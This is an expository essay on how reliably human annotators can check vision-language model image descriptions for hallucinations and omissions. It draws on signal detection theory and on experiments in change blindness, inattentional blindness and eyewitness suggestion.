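# How reliably human annotators can check a model's description against an image

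## The checking task and how its errors are measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. When asked to describe a photograph, it returns a few sentences or paragraphs that are usually fluent and mostly right. To find the errors, developers often have human annotators compare the description with the image and judge whether the two match. Developers use these judgements in test scores and training data, so it matters how often the annotators are mistaken.

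Annotators can look for two kinds of fault. A hallucination is a statement in the description that the image does not support, such as an invented object, a wrong attribute or a wrong count. An omission is something relevant in the image that the description leaves out. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked annotators to mark only hallucinations, by a strict standard. "A beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a tropical beach that could be anywhere, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, had art history students mark both faults in descriptions of artworks. Omissions were much more common. Most of the four models tested made few mistakes, but even the best, GPT-4o, covered only about half of what a museum's expert descriptions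 conveyed.

For training, developers usually collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one labelled better than the other. They can use the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores responses, and then train the vision-language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the vision-language model on the pairs without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a more direct use of human preference data. Neither method checks the labels against the image, so DPO trains on wrong labels as directly as on correct ones.

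### One annotator, one description

Imagine a photograph of a kitchen. A man in a blue apron is slicing bread. Five lemons lie in a bowl beside him, one of them half behind another. The wall by the window is bare and in shade. A small child stands at the man's elbow, reaching for the knife. A model produces these sixty words:

> A man in a green apron stands at a wooden counter, slicing bread with a knife. Four lemons lie in a white bowl beside the cutting board. Behind him, a kettle sits on the stove, and a calendar hangs on the wall next to the window. A cat sleeps on a chair near the door. Sunlight falls on the floor.

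The description gets the apron's colour wrong, miscounts the lemons by one, mentions a calendar that isn't in the image, and omits the child. Everything else it says is true.

These are typical errors. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) had 211 annotators label errors in descriptions from twelve models. About 42% of the errors concerned objects, 31% attributes such as colour, and 11% numbers. The shaded wall is also realistic. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) reports that annotators who corrected drafts from recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, found that the models tended to fill shadowed or blurry regions with specific objects unrelated to the scene.

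The annotator reads the first sentence and splits it into claims. A claim is the smallest part of a description that can be true or false of the image. The sentence has sixteen words and makes seven claims: there is a man, he wears an apron, the apron is green, he stands at a counter, the counter is wooden, he is slicing bread, and he is using a knife. The whole description makes twenty claims, three of them false. This count treats the calendar and its place on the wall as one claim, because if there is no calendar, its stated place is wrong too.

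The number of errors annotators find depends partly on how they divide the text. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered at some length that it was grazing. All three annotators judged the answer to be invented, but one marked four short stretches of it, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the entire answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided some of this variation by having ChatGPT split the responses into claims before human annotators labelled them.

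After reading a claim, the annotator looks for the part of the image it describes. She finds the apron quickly, compares its colour with the word she has just read, and flags or accepts the claim. The lemons take longer because she has to count them and one is half hidden. The calendar is harder still because it isn't in the image, so she has to decide when she has looked enough.

The text of a description doesn't show an annotator what it leaves out. To find omissions, she has to go through the image and check whether the description mentions each thing in it and whether it should. Ananthram and colleagues made this easier by giving their annotators an expert description to compare with the model's. They also told them to correct the model's mistakes mentally before looking for omissions, so that if the model called a blue apron green, they would count one mistake and not also the omission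 of a blue apron. Even so, a detailed judgement took 18 minutes on average, compared with 5 for a rough comparison of two descriptions. Few annotation projects can spend 18 minutes on each description, and an annotator in a hurry will presumably check plausible claims less carefully.

### Two searches, one inside the other

The annotator searches the text for errors, and her targets are the three false claims. For each claim, she also searches the image for the object it names, so her target is first the apron, then the lemons, then the calendar.

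If a description mentions a calendar that is not in the image and the annotator accepts the claim, her mistake counts as a miss in the search for errors in the text, because she overlooked one. The same mistake counts as a false alarm in the search for the calendar in the image, because she reported it as present.

The reverse happens with true claims. Suppose the kettle is half hidden behind the man and she fails to find it. She has missed an object in the image, and if she therefore flags the claim, she has raised a false alarm in the text. (From here on, a miss is an error in the description that the annotator does not flag, and a false alarm is a correct claim that she flags as an error, unless the image search is expressly meant.)

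This affects which evidence from other experiments applies. Experiments in which people overlook objects that are present can help predict how often annotators will wrongly flag true claims about objects they failed to find. They don't directly explain why annotators accept hallucinated objects. Predicting how often annotators will accept an invented object, such as a calendar, requires knowing how often people report absent things as present.

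*Mistaking imagination for reality* found that people who imagine the thing they are looking for become more likely to report that it is present. Reading "a calendar hangs on the wall" may well prompt an annotator to picture one, but it's a guess that reading a caption has the same effect as deliberately imagining something in a laboratory.

This symmetry holds only for claims that something exists. When the description gets the apron's colour or the number of lemons wrong, the annotator still finds the apron and the bowl in the image. If she accepts either error, she made her mistake afterwards, when comparing the colour or counting.

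### Sensitivity, criterion and prevalence

An annotator who flags very few errors may be bad at seeing them, or she may see them well enough but want a lot of evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. Sensitivity is how well an annotator tells errors from correct claims, and the criterion is how much evidence she wants before reporting an error. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

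Suppose the annotator checks fifty descriptions like the one above. They contain 1,000 claims, of which 150 are false.

| | Annotator flags the claim | Annotator accepts the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 105 (hits) | 45 (misses) | 150 |
| Claim is true | 85 (false alarms) | 765 (correct acceptances) | 850 |

Her hit rate H is 105/150, or 0.70. Her false-alarm rate F is 85/850, or 0.10. The theory assumes that each claim leaves her with some feeling of mismatch, stronger on average for false claims than for true ones, and that she flags whatever exceeds her criterion. If the feeling follows a normal curve for each kind of claim, and the curves are equally wide, the distance between their peaks measures her sensitivity. That distance, in standard deviations, is d-prime:

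d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Seventy per cent of the area under the curve lies below 0.52, so z(0.70) = 0.52. Likewise, z(0.10) = −1.28. Her d′ is therefore 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell false claims from true ones.

The criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which gives 0.38. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means the annotator leans towards accepting claims.

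Accuracy is a poor way to grade annotators when most claims are true. Suppose a second annotator has the same d′ as the first but is more reluctant to flag anything. He catches half the errors and wrongly flags about 3.5% of the true claims. He misses 75 errors, compared with her 45, but he judges 89.5% of all claims correctly, compared with her 87%, because he raises only 30 false alarms. Someone who accepted every claim without looking at the images would be right 85% of the time.

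The remedy for checking errors depends on whether the problem is the annotator's ability to see faults or their criterion for reporting them. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors' criterion has changed, and the remedies that work for this would fail if they had become less able to see the faults.

Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain an error, so a prevalence figure means very little unless the report says what counts as an item. In the kitchen example, prevalence is 15% when the items are claims. Three of the description's five sentences contain an error, so prevalence by sentence is 60%. Chen and colleagues count a whole response as hallucinatory if it contains one false claim, which makes prevalence by response 100%.

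Suppose models improve and only 2% of claims are false, while the first annotator keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates. In 1,000 claims, she would catch 14 errors, miss 6 and wrongly flag 98 true claims, so seven of every eight flags would be wrong. Her rates would probably change too. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, the share of mismatched IDs shifted people's criterion but had no detectable effect on d′.

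A single description is far too little to estimate d′ from. Suppose the annotator catches the false claims about the apron and the lemons, misses the one about the calendar, and flags no true claims. Her false-alarm rate is 0 and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formula gives no finite d′. One correction replaces the 0 with half a false alarm, 0.5/17. Another adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of false claims and the number of true claims. The first correction gives a d′ of 2.3 and the second gives 2.2, but one more miss would lower the 2.2 to 1.6.

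The assumption that the curves are equally wide is harder to justify. False claims about images range from a wrongly coloured apron in the middle of the picture to a count that is off by one, so their curve may well be wider than the one for true claims. If it is, d′ changes with the criterion even when the annotator's ability to detect errors stays the same. In a worked example by Stanislaw and Todorov, which uses made-up ratings from one observer, d′ varies from 0.84 to 1.86 depending on the cutoff between yes and no. They suggest that researchers who mainly care about sensitivity use graded ratings or have people choose between alternatives.

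In a preference pair, the annotator chooses between two responses. In theory, an annotator with a d′ of 1.81 who saw one true and one false claim side by side would pick out the false one about 90% of the time, and her criterion would not affect the result. Real pairs are seldom this simple, because both responses may contain errors, the annotator has to find them before she can weigh them, and one response may simply read better.

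### Where the steps can fail

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change between two views when a blink, eye movement, cut or blank screen hides the moment of change. The kitchen photograph never changes, so change blindness doesn't literally apply, but its usual explanation is relevant to the comparing step. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* describes a theory in which people form a stable representation only of the parts of a scene they attend to, and so have nothing to compare with a new view of the other parts. An annotator who checks "four lemons" from memory, without looking back at the picture, may not remember a count to check it against.

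Inattentional blindness is the failure to report a visible but unexpected thing while attention is on another task. The risk is greatest when the annotator works backwards from the image to find what the description omits, because she may not notice the child while she is counting lemons. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* gives the example of a guidewire left inside a patient, which is obvious to radiologists who search for it but easy to miss when they are concentrating on something else. Inattentional blindness is a weaker explanation for errors about the apron or the lemons, because the description has just directed her attention to them.

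Confident misperception is a wrong judgement, held with high confidence, about what is or was in view. It interferes with the step where the annotator decides whether the description matches the image. Unlike an unsure annotator, one who is wrongly sure she saw a calendar has no reason to look again or to leave a note in a comment box, as Mickus and colleagues invited their annotators to do.

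## Laboratory experiments on changes and objects that go unnoticed

### Changes that are hard to find

People can study a photograph for ten seconds without finding a large change that keeps happening in front of them. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, demonstrated this with a flickering display. A computer showed a photograph twice, then showed twice an altered version in which one object had vanished, moved or changed colour. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds and was followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds. The sequence repeated for up to a minute. The observers knew the three possible kinds of change and had practised on six examples. They also had to describe the change, so pressing the key by luck didn't count as finding it.

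Observers found changes faster when the changed object was one that people tended to mention when describing the scene. Five other people had briefly described each scene, and the researchers called an object a central interest if at least three mentioned it and a marginal interest if none did. Observers took 4.7 seconds on average to find changes to central interests and 10.9 seconds to find changes to marginal ones, even though the marginal changes covered a slightly larger area. In some pictures, finding the change took more than 50 seconds. Without the blank screens, observers found the same changes in about 0.9 seconds, whether the object was central or marginal.

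Rensink and colleagues attribute the difference to motion. A change in an otherwise still picture produces a flicker at one spot, which draws attention there. When the whole screen flickers, the observer gets no such signal and has to search the scene object by object. Showing each version for longer, 560 milliseconds without interruption, made no significant difference. People found the change much faster when a word or two on the screen beforehand named the object that would change, and if these cues were always right, marginal changes took about as long to find as central ones. Cues that named some other object did not help.

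People sometimes miss a change in an image even when they have a full minute to find it. Le Moan and Pedersen (2019), in *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, showed 66 people cartoon scenes in which one object changed colour, with each version on screen for 800 milliseconds at a time. Detection times weren't normally distributed for 42 of the 100 scenes, mostly because many people took far longer than the rest or never found the change.

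People also miss changes that happen in front of them in real life. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, Simons and Levin (1998) had an experimenter ask 15 pedestrians on a university campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and the experimenter swapped places with one of the carriers behind it. The new man had different clothes and a clearly different voice. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed, and all 7 were students of about the experimenters' age. Simons and Levin then repeated the experiment on 12 more students, with the experimenters dressed as construction workers. Only 4 reported the swap when asked whether they had seen anything unusual. One student who missed it explained that she had just seen a construction worker; she had registered little else about him.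 Because the samples are small, the estimate that about half of people notice is rough.

### Failures to look, to store and to compare

An observer may miss a change because they never look at the object, look at it without storing its appearance, or store its appearance but never compare it with what comes later. Rensink and colleagues favoured the second explanation, and proposed that each new view overwrites whatever the observer isn't attending to.

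Levin, Seiffert and colleagues (2018), in *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change blindness*, used an eye tracker to try to separate these possibilities. Eighty students watched four instructional videos about online forms and spreadsheets. In each video something on the screen changed, such as a set of icons or the colour of a banner, during a tenth-of-a-second blank. The students knew a change was coming and heard a beep when it happened, but they caught only 57% of the changes.

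Failure to look explains only some of the misses. In 60% of them, the student's gaze had rested on the relevant area for at least 167 milliseconds both before and after the change, and the same was true of 56% of detected changes. Detection was better when students looked longer at the new version, but not when they looked longer at the old one.

Levin and colleagues also asked the students to pick out the old and new versions from pairs of pictures. Students who had missed a change chose correctly 75% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had stored something about the objects but not used it to detect the change. Students who had caught the change scored 92%, which suggests that weaker storage also contributed to the misses. The earlier studies they review had mixed results too. In some studies where one experimenter was swapped for another, people who missed the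 change could hardly recognise either experimenter afterwards. In one video study, people who missed the changes recognised the changed details as well as those who noticed them did.

A missed change therefore doesn't show that the person retained nothing. Simons and Rensink (2005) make this point about their own field in *Change blindness*. A detailed memory might fade before the comparison, be in a form that the comparison can't use, or never be compared at all. They mention an experiment in which a building gradually disappears from a photograph over 12 seconds. Many people don't notice, but when they see the original picture again, they realise that the building had gone.

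People can also notice that something has changed without knowing what. In *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, ten observers saw two portraits of the same woman for 1.5 seconds each, with a one-second blank between them. They had a list of the nine things that might change, including her hat, her glasses and her lipstick. Out of 100 changes, they reported 73 on average but correctly named only 60. Guessing would account for about 9 of the other 13, leaving roughly 4 that they sensed but couldn't identify. The effect is small, but it may be familiar to anyone who has felt that a description was slightly off without finding the wrong word.

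### Unexpected objects

In the experiments described so far, except the person swap, people were looking for a change. In inattentional blindness experiments, people do a different task. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people to judge which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an extra object appeared with the cross. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) summarises the results. About 25% of people missed the object when they were looking straight at the cross and the object was a little to one side. About 75% missed it when the cross was to the side and the object was exactly where they were looking.

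Simons and Chabris then tested whether people would also miss something larger that stayed in view for longer. Their participants watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white and the other in black. The easy task was to count all of one team's passes, and the hard task was to count its bounced and thrown passes separately. Partway through, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. The researchers filmed everyone together for some videos, while for others they filmed the teams and the walker separately and laid the films over one another, which made everybody partly transparent.

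These are the percentages who noticed, with 12 people in each cell:

| Video | Easy, white team | Easy, black team | Hard, white team | Hard, black team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, umbrella | 58 | 92 | 33 | 42 |
| Transparent, gorilla | 8 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| Filmed together, umbrella | 100 | 58 | 83 | 58 |
| Filmed together, gorilla | 42 | 83 | 50 | 58 |

Overall, 54% of viewers noticed the unexpected event. In the famous version, where viewers count the white team's passes in an ordinary film, 5 of 12 saw the gorilla. Another 12 watched a film in which the gorilla stopped in the middle and thumped its chest, and 6 of them noticed it.

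Each condition had only 12 people, so one person changes a result by eight percentage points, and figures that combine conditions are more reliable. Of the people watching the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those watching the white team. Which team people watched made little difference to whether they noticed the umbrella woman, who wore pale colours unlike either team's. The harder task reduced noticing from 56% to 27% in the transparent videos. In the ordinary videos, noticing fell only from 71% to 62%, which could easily be chance.

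People can miss an object even when it stands out. Lumen Learning's *Failures of Awareness* describes an experiment by Most and colleagues in which people tracked black shapes and ignored white ones. About 30% missed a bright red cross, even though it was the only coloured thing on the screen and was visible for five seconds.

### What people know about objects they deny noticing

All of these studies count someone as blind to the object if they say they didn't notice it. But someone who says this might have seen nothing, or might have had a vague impression and thought it too weak to mention. In signal detection terms, the answer depends on both sensitivity and criterion. The usual experiments can't separate the two because every participant is shown the extra object, so there are no false alarms to count.

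In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone, Egeth and Phillips (2025) ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. Each person had only one critical trial, because an extra object would no longer be unexpected on a second. Three of the experiments added the missing trials, in which no extra object appeared but people still had to say whether they had noticed anything unusual or new. Whatever people answered, they then had to guess the object's location, colour or shape.

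The first three experiments used Mack and Rock's cross task, with an extra line on the screen for a fifth of a second. In the last two, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a box while an extra shape moved across the box for five seconds. The table gives the share of people who denied noticing the extra line or shape and how often those people guessed correctly. Chance is 50% in every experiment.

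| Experiment | Denied noticing | Correct guesses among those who denied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red line | 28.6% | side 63.6% |
| 2. Red or blue line | 27.7% | colour 58.5% |
| 3. Red line, with confidence ratings | 30.9% | side 55.8% |
| 4. Black or white shape | 57.3% | colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% |
| 5. Orange or green shape | 29.0% | colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% |

As a group, then, people who deny noticing an object know a little about it. The scores for side in the last two experiments are too close to 50% to count as evidence. The 65.4% for colour is probably inflated, because people in that experiment tended to guess the colour opposite to the one they had been counting, which was also usually the colour of the objects they missed. The fifth experiment was meant to fix this, and its scores were only a few points above chance. A score of 54.5% could mean either that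 everyone had a faint impression of the shape or that one person in eleven saw it clearly and the rest guessed.

People who were shown no extra object rarely reported one. The false-alarm rate was 6.3% in the fourth experiment and 7.2% in the fifth, and The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* reports rates of up to 12%. Together with the hit rates, these figures show that people leaned clearly towards saying no. In the fifth experiment, sensitivity (d′) was 2.01 and the criterion was 0.45. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, about 84% of people would have reported the shape instead of 71%, and false alarms would have risen from 7% to about 16%.

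Researchers disagree about how much this changes the older findings. One reviewer, whose comments appear alongside Nartker and colleagues' paper, calculated how many more people guessed correctly than chance would produce, and moved that number from the "missed it" group to the "noticed it" group. This lowered the share of people who missed the object by about 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the experiment, so by this measure inattentional blindness is nearly unchanged. Nartker and colleagues reject the calculation because it relies on the assumption that people either see an object or don't, whereas they think awareness comes in degrees.

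The same reviewer doubted one of the paper's more surprising results. In the third experiment, 204 people were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 56.4% of them picked the correct side. But 18 of the 204 also said they were highly confident about which side the line had been on, and 14 of those were right. The reviewer thinks these 18 people misread the scale. Nartker and colleagues reply that the two answers are compatible, and that few of the people who confidently reported the line gave similarly odd ratings. Without the 18, the share who picked the correct side drops to about 54%, which guessing could easily produce in a group this size. In the next most confident group, of 601 people, it was 49.4%. It seems safest to rely on the result for everyone who said they noticed nothing unusual, and to treat the result for the most confident group as unsettled.

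A second reviewer raised another possibility, that the correct guesses came from unconscious processing, and asked what it would mean to be aware of a gorilla in a medical scan and still deny seeing it. In its first assessment, eLife called the paper's evidence against the standard view incomplete, partly because the effects were small, but in its final assessment it called the evidence convincing. This dispute matters less for annotation than for theories of consciousness, because an annotator who has a trace of information about an error and doesn't report it has missed the error, whether or not the information was conscious.

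### Open questions and specific ones

An annotator can be asked "Is anything wrong with this description?" or "Is the apron blue or green?" The first question leaves her to decide where to look, what counts as wrong and how sure she needs to be. If she tends to answer no, as people did in these experiments, she will accept some errors that she half noticed. She may not have that tendency, because she is paid to find errors, whereas the participants were answering a surprise question about something that might not have happened.

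More specific questions don't necessarily remove the bias toward answering no. Simons and Chabris asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether people had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. Only one person who said no to the first question reported the event when asked a later one. Nartker and colleagues point out that these are all yes/no questions, and that people may not want to contradict an answer they have just given.

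Specific yes/no questions can also produce false reports. In the construction-worker experiment, when the experimenter asked directly about the swap, three of the students who had first reported nothing unusual said they had noticed it. None could accurately describe a difference between the two men, and Simons and Levin think they probably hadn't noticed. People asked "Did you see the calendar?" may likewise say yes without having seen it.

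Forced choices avoid much of this because "no" isn't one of the answers, but they can still be biased. People have no built-in reason to prefer either answer when choosing which of two sides held the line, but they may favour one colour when naming the colour of a single line. In that task, 78% of the people who had seen no line guessed blue. An annotator asked whether the apron is blue or green might similarly favour green because the description says so.

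Forced choice also helped only a little once the display had gone, at most a few points above chance in the largest experiment. An annotator still has the image, so a specific question probably helps her mainly by prompting her to look at the apron again, much as the cue words did in the flicker task. This is a guess from separate experiments, because people in these studies were never asked about a picture they could still see.

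### How much carries over to annotation

Change blindness can affect annotators even though the kitchen photograph stays on the screen. When there was no blank, people found changes in under a second because the changing object drew their attention. Nothing flickers when a word disagrees with a picture. The disappearing building shows that people can miss a change even without a blank screen if nothing attracts their eye. An annotator can look at the photograph again, but this helps only if something prompts her to do it.

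Some participants in these experiments saw a line for only a fifth of a second, or a gorilla for five seconds, while an annotator can look at an image for as long as her employer and her patience allow. Extra time would surely have helped those participants, so their miss rates shouldn't be used as estimates of an annotator's. But more time helps most when people know where to look, and in the flicker task some people failed to find a repeating change even when given a minute.

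Expecting errors makes a bigger difference, at least for inattentional blindness. In Mack and Rock's experiments, people usually saw the extra object on later trials, when they had reason to expect it. Someone who has been told that descriptions contain invented objects is therefore in a better position to catch them than someone who has not. Expectation helps less with change blindness. Levin's students missed 43% of the changes despite a warning and a beep, and observers who had a list of nine possible changes still failed to report 27 out of 100.

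The best argument against applying these findings to annotation is that the annotator knows from each claim what to check. A claim such as "a man in a green apron" works like a correct cue in the flicker task, where a word or two removed most of the difficulty. The annotator looks at the apron and checks whether it is green, while a flicker-task participant without a cue has to search the scene for an unknown change.

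An annotator has to look back and forth between the text and the image, so she always makes the comparison partly from memory. If she checks one claim at a time, she needs to remember only the word "green" for a second or so, which is easier than remembering a whole scene. It becomes harder if she reads three sentences before looking up, or looks at the photograph once and then judges the text from memory. She may then have stored "a man in an apron making food", as the student stored "a construction worker", and a green apron fits that memory as well as a blue one. Levin's results suggest that even if she remembers the blue apron, she may not think to compare it with the word. Doing something else at the same time makes such failures more likely. *The hazards of perception* (Gunnell, Kunar and colleagues, 2019) notes that people are worse at finding changes while holding a conversation,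 and an annotator comparing two responses may be thinking about tone and helpfulness as well as accuracy.

Directing people's attention to some things also makes them more likely to miss others. Counting the white team's passes, as the experimenters had asked, made people less likely to see a black gorilla. In the fourth of Nartker and colleagues' experiments, people missed 29% of the extra shapes that matched the colour of the squares they were counting, and 87% of those that didn't. Similarly, an annotator checking a description looks for the apron, the lemons and the window it mentions, which leaves her less attention for whatever it omits.

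### Which annotation errors are most affected

These experiments are least useful for explaining why annotators miss invented objects, because when a description mentions a calendar that isn't in the photograph, the annotator has no calendar to overlook. The closest evidence in them is that 6% to 12% of people reported an extra object on trials without one. Those people were answering from memory after the display had gone, and no description had told them what they would see.

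Wrong colours and wrong counts are more exposed to change blindness, but mainly when the annotator works from memory. If she looks at the bowl while she still remembers the word "four", she may miscount the lemons, but not because of change blindness. The half-hidden kettle could still lead to a false alarm, but she knows from the claim to search for it, and knowing what to search for made marginal changes much easier to find in the flicker task.

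The annotator's conditions are closest to the laboratory's when the description omits something in the image. Her attention is elsewhere, and nothing in the text directs it to the omitted object. Every claim in the description is a cue to something else, and cues that named the wrong thing didn't help people in the flicker task. Telling her to look for omissions removes the surprise, which makes her less like someone watching the basketball video and more like an observer searching for an unknown change. This helps, but the search is still slow.

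How long an annotator takes to notice an omission will depend on the object. Rensink and colleagues measured how interesting objects were by asking people to describe the scenes, which is close to asking for captions. Observers found changes to things people mentioned more than twice as fast as changes to things nobody mentioned. Most people would mention the child reaching for the knife, so an annotator who goes through the image at all has a good chance of noticing that the description leaves the child out. If the photograph also showed a gas ring burning at the edge of the frame, she would be more likely to miss its omission, even though it might matter just as much to someone relying on the description.

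## Laboratory experiments on confident mistakes about what was seen

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how much they would notice, report things they never saw, and defend choices they never made. These mistakes affect annotation in different ways, and some of the experiments did not measure confidence, so the mistakes should not all be called overconfidence.

### Overestimating what one would notice

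Most people who haven't heard of change blindness think it wouldn't affect them. Beck, Levin and Angelone call this error "change blindness blindness" in their 2007 paper of the same name, which describes a study from 2000 in which Levin and others asked people whether they would notice certain changes. The predicted success rate was 83%, but only 11% of people in the original experiments had noticed the changes.

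Beck and colleagues had 102 students search a photograph of a room for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. When a student finished, the screen went blank for a fifth of a second and the photograph came back with one object replaced by another. Only 38% of the students could say what had changed. The figure was 65% when the room had four objects and 9% when it had ten. Another 24 students saw the same kind of changes with arrows pointing to them, and 20 thought they would have noticed most of the changes without the arrows or any warning.

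People were much better at predicting the results of a deliberate search. Students who knew that something would change identified 78% of the changes, and people predicted 71%. But they predicted almost the same rate, 68%, for unexpected changes. It seems that people know roughly how well they search, but don't realise how much worse they do when they aren't searching. Telling them about the hunt for the glasses hardly helped, as they still predicted 66%.

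An annotator checking whether there are four lemons is searching deliberately, so her sense of how well she is doing may be about right. Omissions are more of a problem, because after two minutes with the photograph she may feel that she would have noticed anything important the description left out. Beck and colleagues give the example of a witness who didn't see a purse disappear from a waiting room and therefore testifies that the man who walked through took nothing.

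The same belief can make her flag the true claim about the half-hidden kettle if she can't find it. But it shouldn't make her accept the invented calendar, because if she thinks she would notice a calendar, she will take not noticing one as evidence that there isn't one.

People also misjudge what others would notice. Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, showed 80 students a video of a card trick. The magician displays five cards, asks the viewer to think of one, and later shows four cards. The viewer's card is always missing because she has changed all the cards. In the subtle version, the suits changed but the colours did not; for example, the jack of spades became the jack of clubs. In the salient version, a mixture of black and red cards became all red. Of the students who watched the subtle version,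 22.5% noticed the change, compared with 72.5% of those who watched the salient version.

The students then estimated how many people out of ten would notice the change they had just watched. Those who had noticed it said 5.7 on average, and those who had missed it said just under 3. The estimates did not differ significantly between the versions they had watched. The 11 students who missed the salient change guessed that about 2.5 people in ten would notice it, but more than 7 in ten did.

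The students predicted more accurately when they had no experience of the version they were judging. Asked to imagine the one they hadn't watched, they predicted 7.6 out of ten for the salient change and 3.7 for the subtle one, which is close to the true figures. Someone planning an annotation project might make the same mistake as the students. If she spots the wrong apron colour at once, she may decide that one annotator per description is enough.

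### Words that change what people report

People sometimes report seeing an object because somebody mentioned it. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a video of a car accident and asked them how fast a white sports car had been going. For half of them, the question mentioned the car passing a barn, although the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the others.

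A false number had a similar effect. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then answered a question about the leader of the "four" demonstrators, and half about the leader of the "twelve". A week later, the first group recalled an average of 6.4 demonstrators and the second 8.9. Only a tenth of each group repeated the planted number, and without those people the averages were still 6.7 and 8.5. So the planted number mostly shifted people's memories towards it without replacing them.

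What people report seeing also depends on whether an earlier question asked about an object or assumed it was there. In another experiment, Loftus used a film with no school bus in it. She asked some people whether they had seen a school bus, and others whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. She did the same with four other absent things. A week later, people who had been asked the plain questions said they had seen 15.6% of the absent things, compared with 29.2% for people whose questions assumed the things were there and 8.4% for a control group asked neither kind of question.

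Even in the control group, 26% said they had seen a woman pushing a baby carriage, when the film showed a man pushing it. No more than 8% reported any of the other four absent items. Presumably many people in 1975 expected a woman to be pushing the carriage and filled the gap in their memory accordingly. People would likewise be more likely to misremember seeing a calendar on a kitchen wall than on a tree.

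Loftus recorded yes or no answers but not how sure people were, so the false reports were not necessarily confident. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, note that repeated questioning makes witnesses more confident about the details they repeat, so confidence may come later. Loftus's students also had only a memory of a short film, so their errors are a reasonable guide only to those of an annotator who works from memory.

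Words may also affect seeing itself. Lupyan and Spivey (2010), in *Making the Invisible Visible*, flashed letters on a screen and found that people detected a letter better if they had just heard its name. Seeing the letter beforehand didn't help. In a later experiment with hidden pictures, Lupyan and Ward found that the right word made people better at detecting a picture and the wrong word made them worse.

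Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated this with 20 people in *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*. Mirrors showed each eye a different image. One eye saw flashing grey squares, which can keep what the other eye sees out of awareness for some time. On half the trials, the other eye saw a photograph that slowly grew stronger. Participants heard either a word, such as "frog", or a burst of noise before the images appeared, and afterwards had to say whether any object was there. Two further experiments used colour words, one with patches of colour and one with grey photographs of things with a typical colour, such as a banana. The table gives sensitivity (d′) in each experiment.

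| Experiment | Right word | Noise | Wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object names, grey photographs | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.45 |
| Colour words, colour patches | 4.23 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Colour words, grey photographs | 3.75 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

The wrong word reduced sensitivity compared with noise in the first two experiments, but in the third the difference fell just short of significance. In the first, the drop in d′ corresponds to detecting 89% of the photographs instead of 95%. The right word didn't improve sensitivity, so this was only a partial replication. *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness* found the opposite pattern, in which right words brought images into awareness sooner and wrong words didn't delay them. In these studies, people did better after a right word than after a wrong one. The patterns may differ because Forder's words were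 right 80% of the time when there was something to see, which gave people reason to rely on them. An annotator checking a good model has a similar reason to rely on its description.

The most relevant result for invented objects is that people were no more likely to report something in an empty display after a word than after noise, although hearing "frog" did make them more likely to overlook a dog. This is only partly reassuring about the calendar, because participants had to say whether anything was there, not whether a frog was, and because *Mistaking imagination for reality* found more false reports when people deliberately pictured the target.

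The size of the effect probably depends on the image. In their review, *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Linguistic Influence on Perception*, Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken (2025) conclude that a mismatched word can slow recognition, or even cause people to identify the wrong thing when they are hurried or the image is degraded or ambiguous. They add that researchers still disagree about the mechanism. The word "green" is unlikely to make a blue apron look green in the middle of a sharp photograph, but a word could more easily affect what an annotator sees on a shaded wall. *PerceptionRubrics* reported that models tend to invent objects in shadowed and blurry regions, which is also where a word should most influence what an annotator thinks she sees.

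### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's stated choice has been swapped for the alternative. In the original 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked them to explain their choices. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. For the rest, they gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

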